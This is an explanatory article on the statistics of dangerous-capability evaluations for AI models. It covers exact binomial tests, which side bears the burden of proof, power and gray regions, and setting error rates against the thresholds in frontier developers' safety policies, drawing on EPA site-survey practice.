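# Statistical tests for deciding whether an AI model is above or below a safety threshold

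## What a safety threshold is and why a test score does not settle it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies that name the dangerous abilities they test for and set out what they will do once a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies began as voluntary documents. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that have since drawn on them.

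### Thresholds and what they trigger

The core of such a policy is a set of capability thresholds. Each describes something a model might be able to do, and the policy attaches consequences to it. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lies where a model gives meaningful help to "novices", people with only a basic technical background, in creating known biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI calls this level High. A model that reaches it needs safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security during development. At the next level, Critical, the safeguards have to work during development too, and OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. (These are the terms of the April 2025 version. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its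 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it adds safeguards and judges the remaining risk acceptable. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release, and does not need the safeguards tied to those levels. If the developer wrongly concludes that a model is below every level, it could release a dangerous model without those safeguards.

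A capability threshold differs from a risk threshold, which limits the harm itself. Safety engineers usually define risk by the probability and severity of harm (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). A risk threshold might therefore allow no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Nobody can measure that chance directly in a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that developers rely on capabilities because they are easier to evaluate than risk, and suggest that risk thresholds can help set capability thresholds. In practice, the two are often only loosely linked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of the policies, gives OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave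 injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but finds no explicit link between that definition and the capability thresholds. So even proof that a model is below a capability threshold would not establish the probability of catastrophe.

A safety threshold also differs from the pass mark of a single evaluation. An evaluation is a structured test, such as a set of questions or hacking exercises, and its pass mark is a score. OpenAI runs automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed beforehand that suggest a model may have reached the capability threshold. An internal group then uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether it has. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model reaches the critical level, leaving a safety buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet say in much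 detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

A test score can fail to show whether a model has crossed a safety threshold for reasons unrelated to statistics. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, says that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, and a test can measure the skill without measuring whether it does that. Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, so OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on capability. Even if the tasks were the right ones and the model did its best on every one, chance would still affect the score, so the score alone would not settle whether the model is above the threshold.

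### Six tasks out of twenty

Suppose a developer decides that a model is over the safety threshold if it can solve at least half the tasks in a certain dangerous class. Its testers draw 20 tasks at random from the class and let the model attempt each one once. The model solves 6, or 30%, so it looks comfortably below the 50% threshold.

The limit, however, applies to the model's true success rate, which is the share of tasks it would solve if the testers could try every task of that class. The 20 tasks are a sample, and a different 20 might have produced 4 successes, or 9. The testers need to determine whether a model over the limit could plausibly have scored as low as 6.

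A hypothesis test puts this in a fixed form. It starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data would be surprising if it were true, and sets against it an alternative hypothesis, which the tester accepts only when the data are that surprising. A cautious tester makes danger the null. Writing *p* for the true success rate:

- null hypothesis: *p* ≥ 50% (the model is at or over the limit)
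- alternative hypothesis: *p* < 50% (the model is below it)

Among models that fit the null, one at exactly 50% is the most likely to score low by luck. Each task is a coin toss for that model, and a fair coin gives six heads or fewer in 20 tosses about 5.8% of the time. This figure is the p-value, the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as favourable to the alternative as the one observed. It is not the probability that the model is dangerous, which also depends on how likely danger was before the test.

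Whether 5.8% is surprising enough depends on the significance level, the highest rate of wrongly rejecting a true null that the tester is willing to tolerate. The usual choice is 5%. At that level, 6 successes out of 20 do not rule out a true rate of 50%, but 5 would, because a fair coin gives 5 or fewer heads in 20 flips only 2.1% of the time. A tester who had chosen 10% would have cleared the model with 6 successes. Some cutoff is necessary, but it is meaningful only if the tester fixes it before seeing the score. The pass mark also has to be lower than the limit. To rule out a true rate of 50% with 20 tasks at the 5% level, the pass mark has to be 5 out of 20, or 25%.

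The test can go wrong in two ways. It can reject the null when the null is true, so that the developer declares a model below the threshold when it is not. The significance level caps how often this error, called a false clearance, happens. The test can also fail to show that a model is below the threshold when it is. If the developer then declares the model above the threshold, that is a false alarm. In safety testing, a false clearance is usually the worse error. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much AI helps people do harm, argues for this reason that such studies should guard mainly against false clearances, whereas researchers in behavioural science mostly guard against false alarms.

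Power is the probability that a test reaches the conclusion it was designed to test for when that conclusion is true. Suppose the model's true rate is 30%, the same as its score. With 20 tasks and a pass mark of 5, the test would clear the model only 42% of the time, even though it is well under the 50% limit. With 40 tasks, the power is 81%. A score of 30% would also be stronger evidence, because a model with a true rate of 50% would score 12 or fewer out of 40 less than 1% of the time, so the tester could rule out that rate. The tester therefore needs to know the number of trials as well as the percentage to judge which side of the threshold a model is on.

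A confidence interval presents the same information as a range. For 6 out of 20, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to about 54%. The 95% belongs to the method: over many repeated tests, intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. This interval guards against error in both directions, but someone who wants to know only whether the model is under a limit needs just the upper end. A one-sided confidence bound puts the whole 5% allowance for error there. In the example the upper bound is about 51%, which is over the limit by a hair. The bound and the test always agree, since the upper bound falls below 50% exactly when the test rejects the null. (How to compute such bounds from the binomial distribution is a matter for later.)

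### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "safe"

Suppose the testers instead take safety as the null hypothesis, meaning a true rate of 50% or less, and raise the alarm only if the data reject it. At the 5% significance level, that takes at least 15 successes out of 20. A model with a true rate of 60%, clearly over the limit, reaches 15 in only 13% of tests. In the other 87%, the testers can truthfully report "no significant evidence that the model exceeds the limit", and a hurried reader will take the model to be safe.

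The problem is worse in smaller studies. On a four-task test, a model with a 50% chance of solving each task would solve all four 6.25% of the time. This is above the 5% cutoff for significance, so even a perfect score would not be significant. If a nonsignificant result counted as a pass, every model would pass this test, and developers who wanted a pass would have an incentive to test as little as possible.

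Comparisons between two models have the same weakness. Suppose an older model, already accepted as safe, had solved 2 of 20 such tasks and the new one solved 6. A standard test would find no significant difference, even though the new model solved three times as many. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulated eight widely used safety test suites on two models, one giving unsafe responses to 1% of prompts and the other to 0.5%. The chance of detecting that difference ranged from 14.9%, for a suite of 250 prompts, to 59.3%, for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. With any of these suites, a finding of "no difference" is therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally safe. The paper also notes that it is easier to show that one model's rate of unsafe responses is below a stated limit than to tell two models apart, and several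 suites that are too small to compare models are large enough to test one against a limit.

In all these cases, a test that finds nothing is evidence that a capability is absent only to the extent that the test would probably have detected the capability if it were present. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore treat absence as the alternative hypothesis, which is supported only if *k* successes in *n* trials are enough to reject the claim that the true success rate is at or above the limit. They reanalyzed published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of an absent capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, gives a similar warning about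 the most realistic tests it describes. A negative result in these tests may reflect the design of the experiment or a sample so small that noise hides the capability.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers stop reporting "no significant difference" as reassurance and test directly whether the effect is small enough. A noninferiority test checks whether a new model is more dangerous than its comparator by more than a margin, a difference chosen beforehand as too small to matter. An equivalence test checks whether the difference lies within the margin in both directions. An indifference zone is a range of true values around the threshold where either verdict would be tolerable, so testers need not run thousands of trials to tell 49% from 51%.

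### Three verdicts

A textbook test has two outcomes, rejecting the null or not, and that invites people to read "not rejected" as "true". For a safety threshold it is more honest to run the test in both directions and allow three verdicts. The model is below the threshold if the upper confidence bound is under the limit, and above it if the lower bound is over the limit. If neither holds, the result is inconclusive. With 20 tasks, a limit of 50% and 95% confidence on each side, 0 to 5 successes rule the model out, 15 to 20 rule it in, and everything from 6 to 14 is inconclusive. How often each verdict comes up depends on the true rate:

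| True success rate | Verdict "below" | Inconclusive | Verdict "above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% | under 1% |
| 30% | 42% | 58% | under 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| 60% | under 1% | 87% | 13% |
| 80% | under 1% | 20% | 80% |

False verdicts are rare throughout. The tradeoff is the middle column, where the values are largest for models near the limit because those are the hardest to decide. Adding tasks reduces these values, but never to zero for a model exactly at the limit.

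The invented model, with its 6 successes, falls in that column. "Inconclusive" means that the data don't settle what the model can do, so further testing may move the verdict either way. Real models can get this result too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) put the model over the threshold.

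## Stating the claim to be tested and which side bears the burden of proof

The testers in the invented example had chosen a class of tasks, a limit of 50%, one attempt per task, a presumption of danger and a 5% significance level before the model attempted its first task. Real policies rarely specify all of these. Ziosi and colleagues describe how risk-management standards put such choices at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. Making these choices before testing matters for all of them, as it does for the significance level, because changing any one can turn the same test result from a pass into a fail.

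### From policy wording to a quantity

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is one of the easier ones to measure because a measured ratio can be compared with a fixed number, 2. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if, among other routes, AI capabilities improve at double the baseline rate, with two years of baseline progress happening in one. For example, if a normal year multiplies computing power by 3 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, progress is 9-fold, and a doubled rate would make it 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, but this condition has no numerical cutoff.

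The same policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is much harder to turn into a test. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence now holds such weapons back. Footnotes add some details. The users are a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. The experts number perhaps in the hundreds. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But the policy sets no success rate for the team. A tester could set one by comparing the team's chance of finishing the design using the model with its chance when helped by one of the specialists, and calling the model a substitute if the first is at least, say, half the second. But that fraction would be the tester's own choice, and nobody could run the experiment, since it would mean building the weapon. The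 test has to use safer proxy tasks, so its result supports a claim only about those tasks.

Vague wording of this kind is common. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the cyber thresholds in company policies and found terms such as "meaningful uplift" and "material uplift" with no figure attached. The coding company Magic is an exception, because one of its criteria is a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker pays to find zero-days (software flaws that defenders don't yet know about). Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative even where the estimates are uncertain, because otherwise nobody can tell when a model is getting close to one.

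Trials of human uplift produce a numerical result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's trials with experts, the uplift in raw protocol scores was 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, against a mark of 2 that the company had set beforehand. But a ratio doesn't show how often people succeed. A model that raises people's chance of success from 2% to 4% has the same ratio as one that raises it from 40% to 80%, but the second adds twenty times as many successes. Whether the ratio or the number of added successes matters more depends on whether the policy is about the help a model gives or the harm that follows.

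The choice of baseline can also change the verdict. OpenAI measures biological assistance against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses 2023 models for its novel-weapons threshold. Amazon's cyber threshold, which Jackson and colleagues quote, requires uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. That baseline rises whenever a rival releases something better, so a model could drop below Amazon's threshold without changing.

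Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Anterola and colleagues discuss a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, on which models did up to 59% better when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and the gains had not levelled off at the top of that range. A limit that doesn't specify the budget therefore becomes more permissive as computing gets cheaper. The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. With a limit of 50%, the model is far below it on a single attempt but above it on ten. The ten-attempt figure is relevant for an attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't, while a novice who cannot tell a correct laboratory protocol from a wrong one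 has to rely on the first answer.

With these choices made, a claim might read: "Given a fixed set of tools and 100 million tokens per attempt, the model completes the whole 32-step attack in fewer than 20% of attempts." An outsider could check this claim, but it covers only repeated attempts on one simulated network, so even a thousand attempts would tell the tester little about other networks. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers who publish such claims at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, list each one with its scope, the materials needed to evaluate it, and the uncertainty from elicitation and later changes to the model. Under this proposal, researchers who cannot show the materials even to confidential reviewers could no longer use the result to support a statement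 that a model is "below threshold".

### Where the limit comes from

The 20% in that claim is arbitrary so far. Published limits often look no better from outside, since developers almost never publish the reasoning behind an uplift threshold, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. Anterola and colleagues try to supply some reasoning by starting from harm. For each kind of attack they multiply the number of attempts in a year (*N*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm per success (*h*). The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it:

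added harm per year = Σ (*N*<sub>AI</sub> × *P*<sub>AI</sub> × *h*<sub>AI</sub> − *N*<sub>0</sub> × *P*<sub>0</sub> × *h*<sub>0</sub>)

The sum has one term for each kind of attack. In the figures for a world without AI, for example, the term for password phishing and account theft is 80 million attempts a year, multiplied by a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion a year.

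To set a capability limit, one starts with a tolerable amount of harm and solves the formula for the capability that would produce it. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of intrusion, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs $10 million. A regulator will accept $100 million a year in added harm. If the model changes only the success rate, this allows 10 extra successes in 1,000 attempts, so the limit is 3%. With 10,000 attempts a year, the limit would be 2.1%. A tenfold error in the number of attempts, which nobody knows well, therefore changes the allowed increase tenfold. The limit must also be converted from a success rate for real attackers to a score on a simulated network, and the formula does not cover that conversion.

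The calculation gives about $67.9 billion a year in added cyber harm for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, if anyone can use the model through a public interface. Anterola and colleagues compare this with the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. To bring the estimate below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what the public interface allows. The comparison is loose because the statute counts damage from a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small incidents.

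The inputs are even more uncertain. The calculation assumes that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, but the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the split between kinds of attack to add up to that total, and they present their figures for how much each form of restricted access helps as guesses. They also count AI's help to defenders as zero, although 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill attacks, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented all the added harm from low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain. The added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion throughout this range, but the finding that vetted access might be acceptable does not always hold.

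The lowest trigger they propose for the cyber limit is any completion of the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, because no model before 2026 had completed it even once. It is odd that this trigger does not come from their calculation. They write that it would stand even if the harm figures changed. That makes the limit less dependent on those figures, but it also means that the calculation supports having a limit somewhere in the region without determining exactly where.

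For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found that they could not set a limit. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, each assuming success at the earlier ones. Analysts can correct a bad cyber estimate against breach reports, but the base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is practically zero, so they have no comparable data. The paper instead specifies a trigger for later use. It would fire when simulations built on expert estimates show an uplift in overall success above a ratio fixed in advance, such as 2, at the 90th percentile. The uplift would have to come mainly from the stages that now hold attackers back, such as acquiring materials and delivering the weapon. A model that improves only the planning stage, where AI already helps a great deal, would not set off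 the trigger.

Their limit for automated AI research is based on the companies' own thresholds rather than on harm. They took the least demanding reading of those thresholds, which was progress at five times the trend rate for at least three months. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up sustained "for several months", and Anthropic's is a twofold speed-up over a year. If "several" means three, both amount to 12 months of extra progress, since (5 − 1) × 3 = (2 − 1) × 12 = 12.

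This limit at least produces a verdict that others can check. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161. That is about 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4, well short of the limit of 5 times. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a published document and warn of some imprecision, but only a large error would change the verdict, since Mythos Preview gained 16 points and would have needed 30. The slope of the baseline is less certain, because it rests on only two earlier models.

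In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give a more general defence of deriving capability limits from tolerable harm. Other industries already have explicit limits on risk. US aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler et al. argue that such limits would tie companies' decisions to what society cares about, direct safety spending more consistently, and make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after it has seen the estimate. But they grant that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to weigh harms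 against benefits, and Koessler et al. think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so. They would therefore not let risk thresholds determine capability thresholds on their own. The cyber calculation tends to support their view, because it is useful for showing which guesses matter but much too uncertain to choose between a limit of 10% and one of 20%.

### Presumed safe or presumed dangerous

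The earlier claim about the 32-step attack set a limit of 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed that model as High. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 as completing none of its 10 attempts.

A tester who presumes that the model is safe takes as the null hypothesis a true completion rate of 20% or less. Zero completions in ten attempts are no evidence against that, so the model passes. A tester who presumes that the model is dangerous takes as the null a true rate of 20% or more. A model with a rate of exactly 20% would fail all ten attempts with probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 10.7%. This is above the 5% cutoff, so the tester cannot reject the null, and the model is not cleared. The two testers reach different conclusions from the same score, limit and significance level. Opus 4.5, an older model, failed all 15 of its attempts, which clears it under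 either presumption because 0.8<sup>15</sup> is 3.5%. Under the presumption of danger, the two models get different results only because Opus 4.5 had five more attempts.

The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose is based on the presumption that the model is safe. It fires when the lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero. That happens whenever the model completes the attack at least once, so one success in ten attempts is enough. The verdict can therefore depend on "a single noisy draw", which they chose a bound to avoid. A single success can't be a false alarm in the strict sense, since a model whose true completion rate is zero will never succeed in a test. But a model that completes 5% of attempts would fail all ten in 60% of tests, and the trigger would not fire.

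They could hardly have presumed danger with a limit of zero, because no finite number of failures can show that a rate is exactly zero. US agencies faced the same difficulty when deciding whether a radioactive site was clean enough for other uses.

Radiation surveyors use the *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) maintains with three other federal bodies. They divide a site into units, measure the radioactivity left in each, and decide whether the unit meets the criteria for release. In Scenario A, the null hypothesis is that the unit exceeds the criteria, and the measurements have to show otherwise. In Scenario B, the null is that the unit meets them. When results are uncertain, EPA prefers to err towards failing a clean unit, since that protects health and the environment. One case it gives for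 Scenario B is a criterion of no added radioactivity, because nobody can prove that a unit is below zero. The EPA Science Advisory Board (2025) supported including Scenario B in the revised manual. Surveyors who use Scenario B also have to name a second level, above the limit, which the survey must be able to detect. The AI trigger has no such level. If its designers had set one at 5%, they would have seen that ten attempts are too few.

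Switching the null hypothesis swaps the meaning of the two error rates. In AI terms:

| | Presumed dangerous (Scenario A) | Presumed safe (Scenario B) |
|---|---|---|
| The significance level limits | false clearances | false alarms |
| A test with low power tends to | fail safe models | pass dangerous models |
| A better test helps | the developer | the regulator |

The last row is about incentives. Under Scenario A, a site operator with clean land gains from a thorough survey, because a poor one will probably leave the land unreleased, which mostly hurts the operator. Under Scenario B, the operator gains nothing from thoroughness, and EPA tells regulators to watch the design and execution of the survey closely. EPA also requires a calculation afterwards, using the actual number of usable samples and the actual variability, to confirm that the survey had enough power.

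AI policies seldom state which presumption they use. Read literally, Anthropic's policy uses opposite presumptions at two stages. Anthropic will consider the automated-research threshold met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds, so a model is presumed to be below the threshold until someone shows otherwise. Once a model passes the threshold, the burden shifts to the developer, and Anthropic recommends that the developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. If weak testing fails to show that a model has passed the threshold, the developer's burden never applies.

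### The gray region

Whichever side bears the burden of proof, some units will be too close to the limit to call. EPA has planners define a "gray region" in advance, a range of true values in which the consequences of a wrong decision are relatively minor. In Scenario A it runs from the limit down to a cautious estimate of the actual contamination level, and in Scenario B it runs from the limit up to the second level. Planners then choose error rates for the two edges and accept that between them, errors of the kind that the significance level does not limit will be common. If a model is presumed dangerous and the limit is 50%, a gray region from 30% to 50% means that the developer wants a good chance of clearing a model at 30% and accepts that one at 45% will probably fail.

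The width of the region largely decides the size of the test. EPA divides the width, Δ, by the standard deviation of the measurements, σ, and the number of measurements needed depends almost entirely on this ratio. A common approximation is

*n* ≈ (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² ÷ (Δ/σ)²

where *z*<sub>α</sub> and *z*<sub>β</sub> come from the normal curve and grow as the tolerated error rates shrink. For a 5% significance level and 80% power the top line is about 6.2. Halving the ratio quadruples the number of trials.

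EPA advises planners to keep Δ/σ, the width of the gray region divided by the standard deviation, above 1 whenever possible, but most tests of AI models can't meet that target. When each task ends in success or failure, σ is about 0.5 if the success rate is near 50%. A gray region 20 percentage points wide then has a ratio of 0.4 and needs about 39 tasks. A ratio of 1 would require a region 50 points wide.

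The other remedy is a less noisy measurement. Testers could score the 32-step attack by the number of steps completed, which gives more information per attempt than pass or fail. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, according to Anterola and colleagues, but GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6. If the damage comes from finishing the attack, the average step count misses this important difference, even though it is more precise.

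### Setting the error rates from their costs

The 5% significance level is a habit. To see what it assumes, suppose that testers run 40 tasks against a limit of 50% and treat every model they do not clear as above the threshold. The model is equally likely to be one at exactly 50%, which they should stop, or one at 30%, which they should clear. The best pass mark is the one with the lowest expected cost, and it depends on how much worse a false clearance is than a false alarm:

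| Cost of a false clearance, relative to a false alarm | Best pass mark, out of 40 | False clearances at 50% | False alarms at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 15 | 7.7% | 12% |
| 10 times | 13 | 1.9% | 30% |
| 100 times | 10 | 0.1% | 69% |

A 5% significance level gives a pass mark of 14. In this example that is the cheapest choice only if a false clearance costs between about two and five times as much as a false alarm. For a threshold that concerns mass-casualty weapons, this is hard to believe. (If dangerous models are rarer than safe ones, the pass marks rise; rules that act directly on the probability of being above the limit come later.)

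EPA also wants the error rates to reflect the risk of a wrong decision, and one factor it considers is how steeply harm rises past the limit. Radiation protection treats risk as proportional to dose, so a site 10% over the limit is treated as 10% riskier than one at the limit. A fairly high error rate at the limit can then be tolerable if errors become rare further above it. Where harm jumps at some level, the error rate there has to be low. AI thresholds could be of either kind. Going from never finishing a network attack to sometimes finishing one looks more like a jump than saving a novice 10% more time does.

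The choice of significance level should also depend on how cautious the limit already is. If the limit includes a wide safety factor, a strict significance level counts the same caution twice. EPA notes that error rates smaller than the uncertainty in the risk estimates may be neither cost-effective nor necessary. This applies fairly strongly to limits derived from a harm model whose inputs could be off by a factor of ten. Cutting false clearances from 1% to 0.1% does little good if the limit should have been 3% instead of 20%.

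The usual complaint about presuming danger is that it makes clearance too hard to obtain. EPA concedes much of this, noting that under Scenario A, a high percentage of units slightly below the limit may fail unless surveyors take many measurements. The problem is worse in the bottom row of the table. At a cost ratio of 100, the 40-task test fails 69% of models whose true rate is 30%, well below the limit, so a developer could reasonably question whether the test is useful.

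Running more tasks often costs little compared with the errors it prevents. With 100 tasks and the same weighting of the two errors, the best pass mark is 34. False clearances stay at about 0.1%, and false alarms for a model with a true rate of 30% fall to 16%. Models far below the limit don't need the extra tasks. One with a true rate of 10% would pass the original 20-task test, with its pass mark of 5, about 99% of the time. So the expense falls on developers whose models are close to the limit. They can pay for more testing or add the safeguards that the policy would require above the threshold.

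Under Scenario A, site owners choose between paying for more samples and paying for cleanup they may not need. Presuming safety, as Scenario B does, shifts the consequences of taking too few samples to the people who later live on the site, because the survey can release it while it is still contaminated.

This reply works best for automated tests, where sixty more tasks may cost little. It is weaker for trials in which people attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help, because each extra participant takes money and weeks of supervision. A developer who has to presume the model is dangerous in such trials may never be able to afford one large enough to clear a model that is only moderately below the limit. The developer may then be wiser to spend the money on safeguards than on trying to clear the model.

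## Showing that a success rate is below a limit

The simplest claim a developer may have to prove is that a single success rate is below a limit, as with the invented model that succeeded on 6 of 20 tasks when the limit was 50%. In general, the model attempts *n* randomly drawn tasks once each and succeeds on *k* of them. The limit is *p*<sub>0</sub>, and the significance level is α. Under a presumption of danger, the null hypothesis is again that the true success rate *p* is at or above *p*<sub>0</sub>. The lower the limit, the more trials the developer needs to reject this hypothesis.

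### The exact binomial test

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *k* or fewer successes is

P(*X* ≤ *k*) = Σ<sub>*i*=0…*k*</sub> C(*n*, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>

Each term is the chance of exactly *i* successes, and C(*n*, *i*) counts the ways of placing *i* successes among *n* attempts. The sum shrinks as *p* grows, so the p-value is the sum at *p* = *p*<sub>0</sub>. The testers clear the model if the p-value is at most α. Statisticians call the test exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation.

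Take a limit of 10% and an α of 5%. A model at the limit fails all of *n* tasks with probability 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5.2% for 28 tasks and 4.7% for 29. So 29 tasks is the smallest test that can clear any model, and it clears only models that never succeed. With 46 tasks the testers can allow one success, and with 61 they can allow two:

| Result needed to clear the model | Cleared if true rate is 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
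|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 29 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% | 75% |
| At most 1 in 46 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% | 92% |
| At most 2 in 61 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% | 98% |

All three designs give nearly the same protection against false clearance, but they differ in power. A model with a true success rate of 2%, a fifth of the limit, has only a slightly better than even chance of passing the 29-task test. None of the three designs has enough power for a model with a true rate of 5%, which would need a test of about 180 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing.

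More tasks do not always help, because the pass mark moves in whole steps. A 45-task test still allows no successes, and a model with a true rate of 2% passes it only 40% of the time, less often than it passes the 29-task test. Testers also have to choose the design before they start. Suppose they run 29 tasks, see one success, and then add 17 more in the hope of passing under the 46-task rule. For a model at the limit, this raises the chance of clearance to 7.2%. (Tests designed for stopping early come later.)

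To find the upper confidence bound, the tester solves P(*X* ≤ *k*) = α for the true rate, *p*<sub>U</sub>, instead of fixing the limit and calculating the probability. The test rejects every true rate above *p*<sub>U</sub>. With no successes in 29 trials the bound is 9.8%, and with one success it is 15.3%. Software computes the bound as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. *RubricWorld* (2026), which uses these bounds to certify changes to the grading rubrics of automated graders, notes that the beta distribution is used here only for computation and does not represent a prior belief.

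### When the model never succeeds

With no successes the equation for the bound reduces to (1 − *p*<sub>U</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> = α, so

*p*<sub>U</sub> = 1 − α<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n* for α = 5%

This approximation is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The rule is slightly conservative. For 29 trials it gives 10.3% instead of 9.8%, so a tester using it with a 10% limit would fail a model that the exact test clears. If α is 1%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

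Medical researchers have long used the rule for side effects that a trial did not observe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no side effects does not show that a treatment causes none, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For an AI model, the bound accounts only for the sample size, not for how thorough or long the testing was.

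The formula also gives the fewest trials that can show any model's success rate is below a given limit: 5 for a limit of 50%, 14 for 20%, 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A test with fewer trials has no power. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an evaluation in which models had to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens that would both assemble correctly and escape gene-synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic set the threshold at full success on at least one pathogen, and no model reached it. If the ten pathogens were a random sample of some larger class, the upper bound on the success rate would be 26%. A model that could succeed on one in ten pathogens in that class would fail on all ten in 35% of tests.

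Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out the exact test and its power curves for negative claims in general. They also cover early stopping and corrections for testing several capabilities at once. Their finding that several published evaluations had too little power depends on a limit they had to infer, since a policy that only refers to "meaningful uplift" doesn't specify *p*<sub>0</sub>. Ten failures in ten trials can rule out a success rate of 26%, but are far too few to rule out 1%. A developer can therefore dispute the finding of low power by naming a higher limit, but then has to defend that limit.

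### Why the usual error bars fail

Most error bars on AI evaluations assume that the observed success rate is approximately normally distributed. The tester computes the standard error of that rate, √(*k*/*n* × (1 − *k*/*n*) ÷ *n*), and adds 1.645 standard errors to the rate to get a one-sided 95% upper bound. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors of this kind for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

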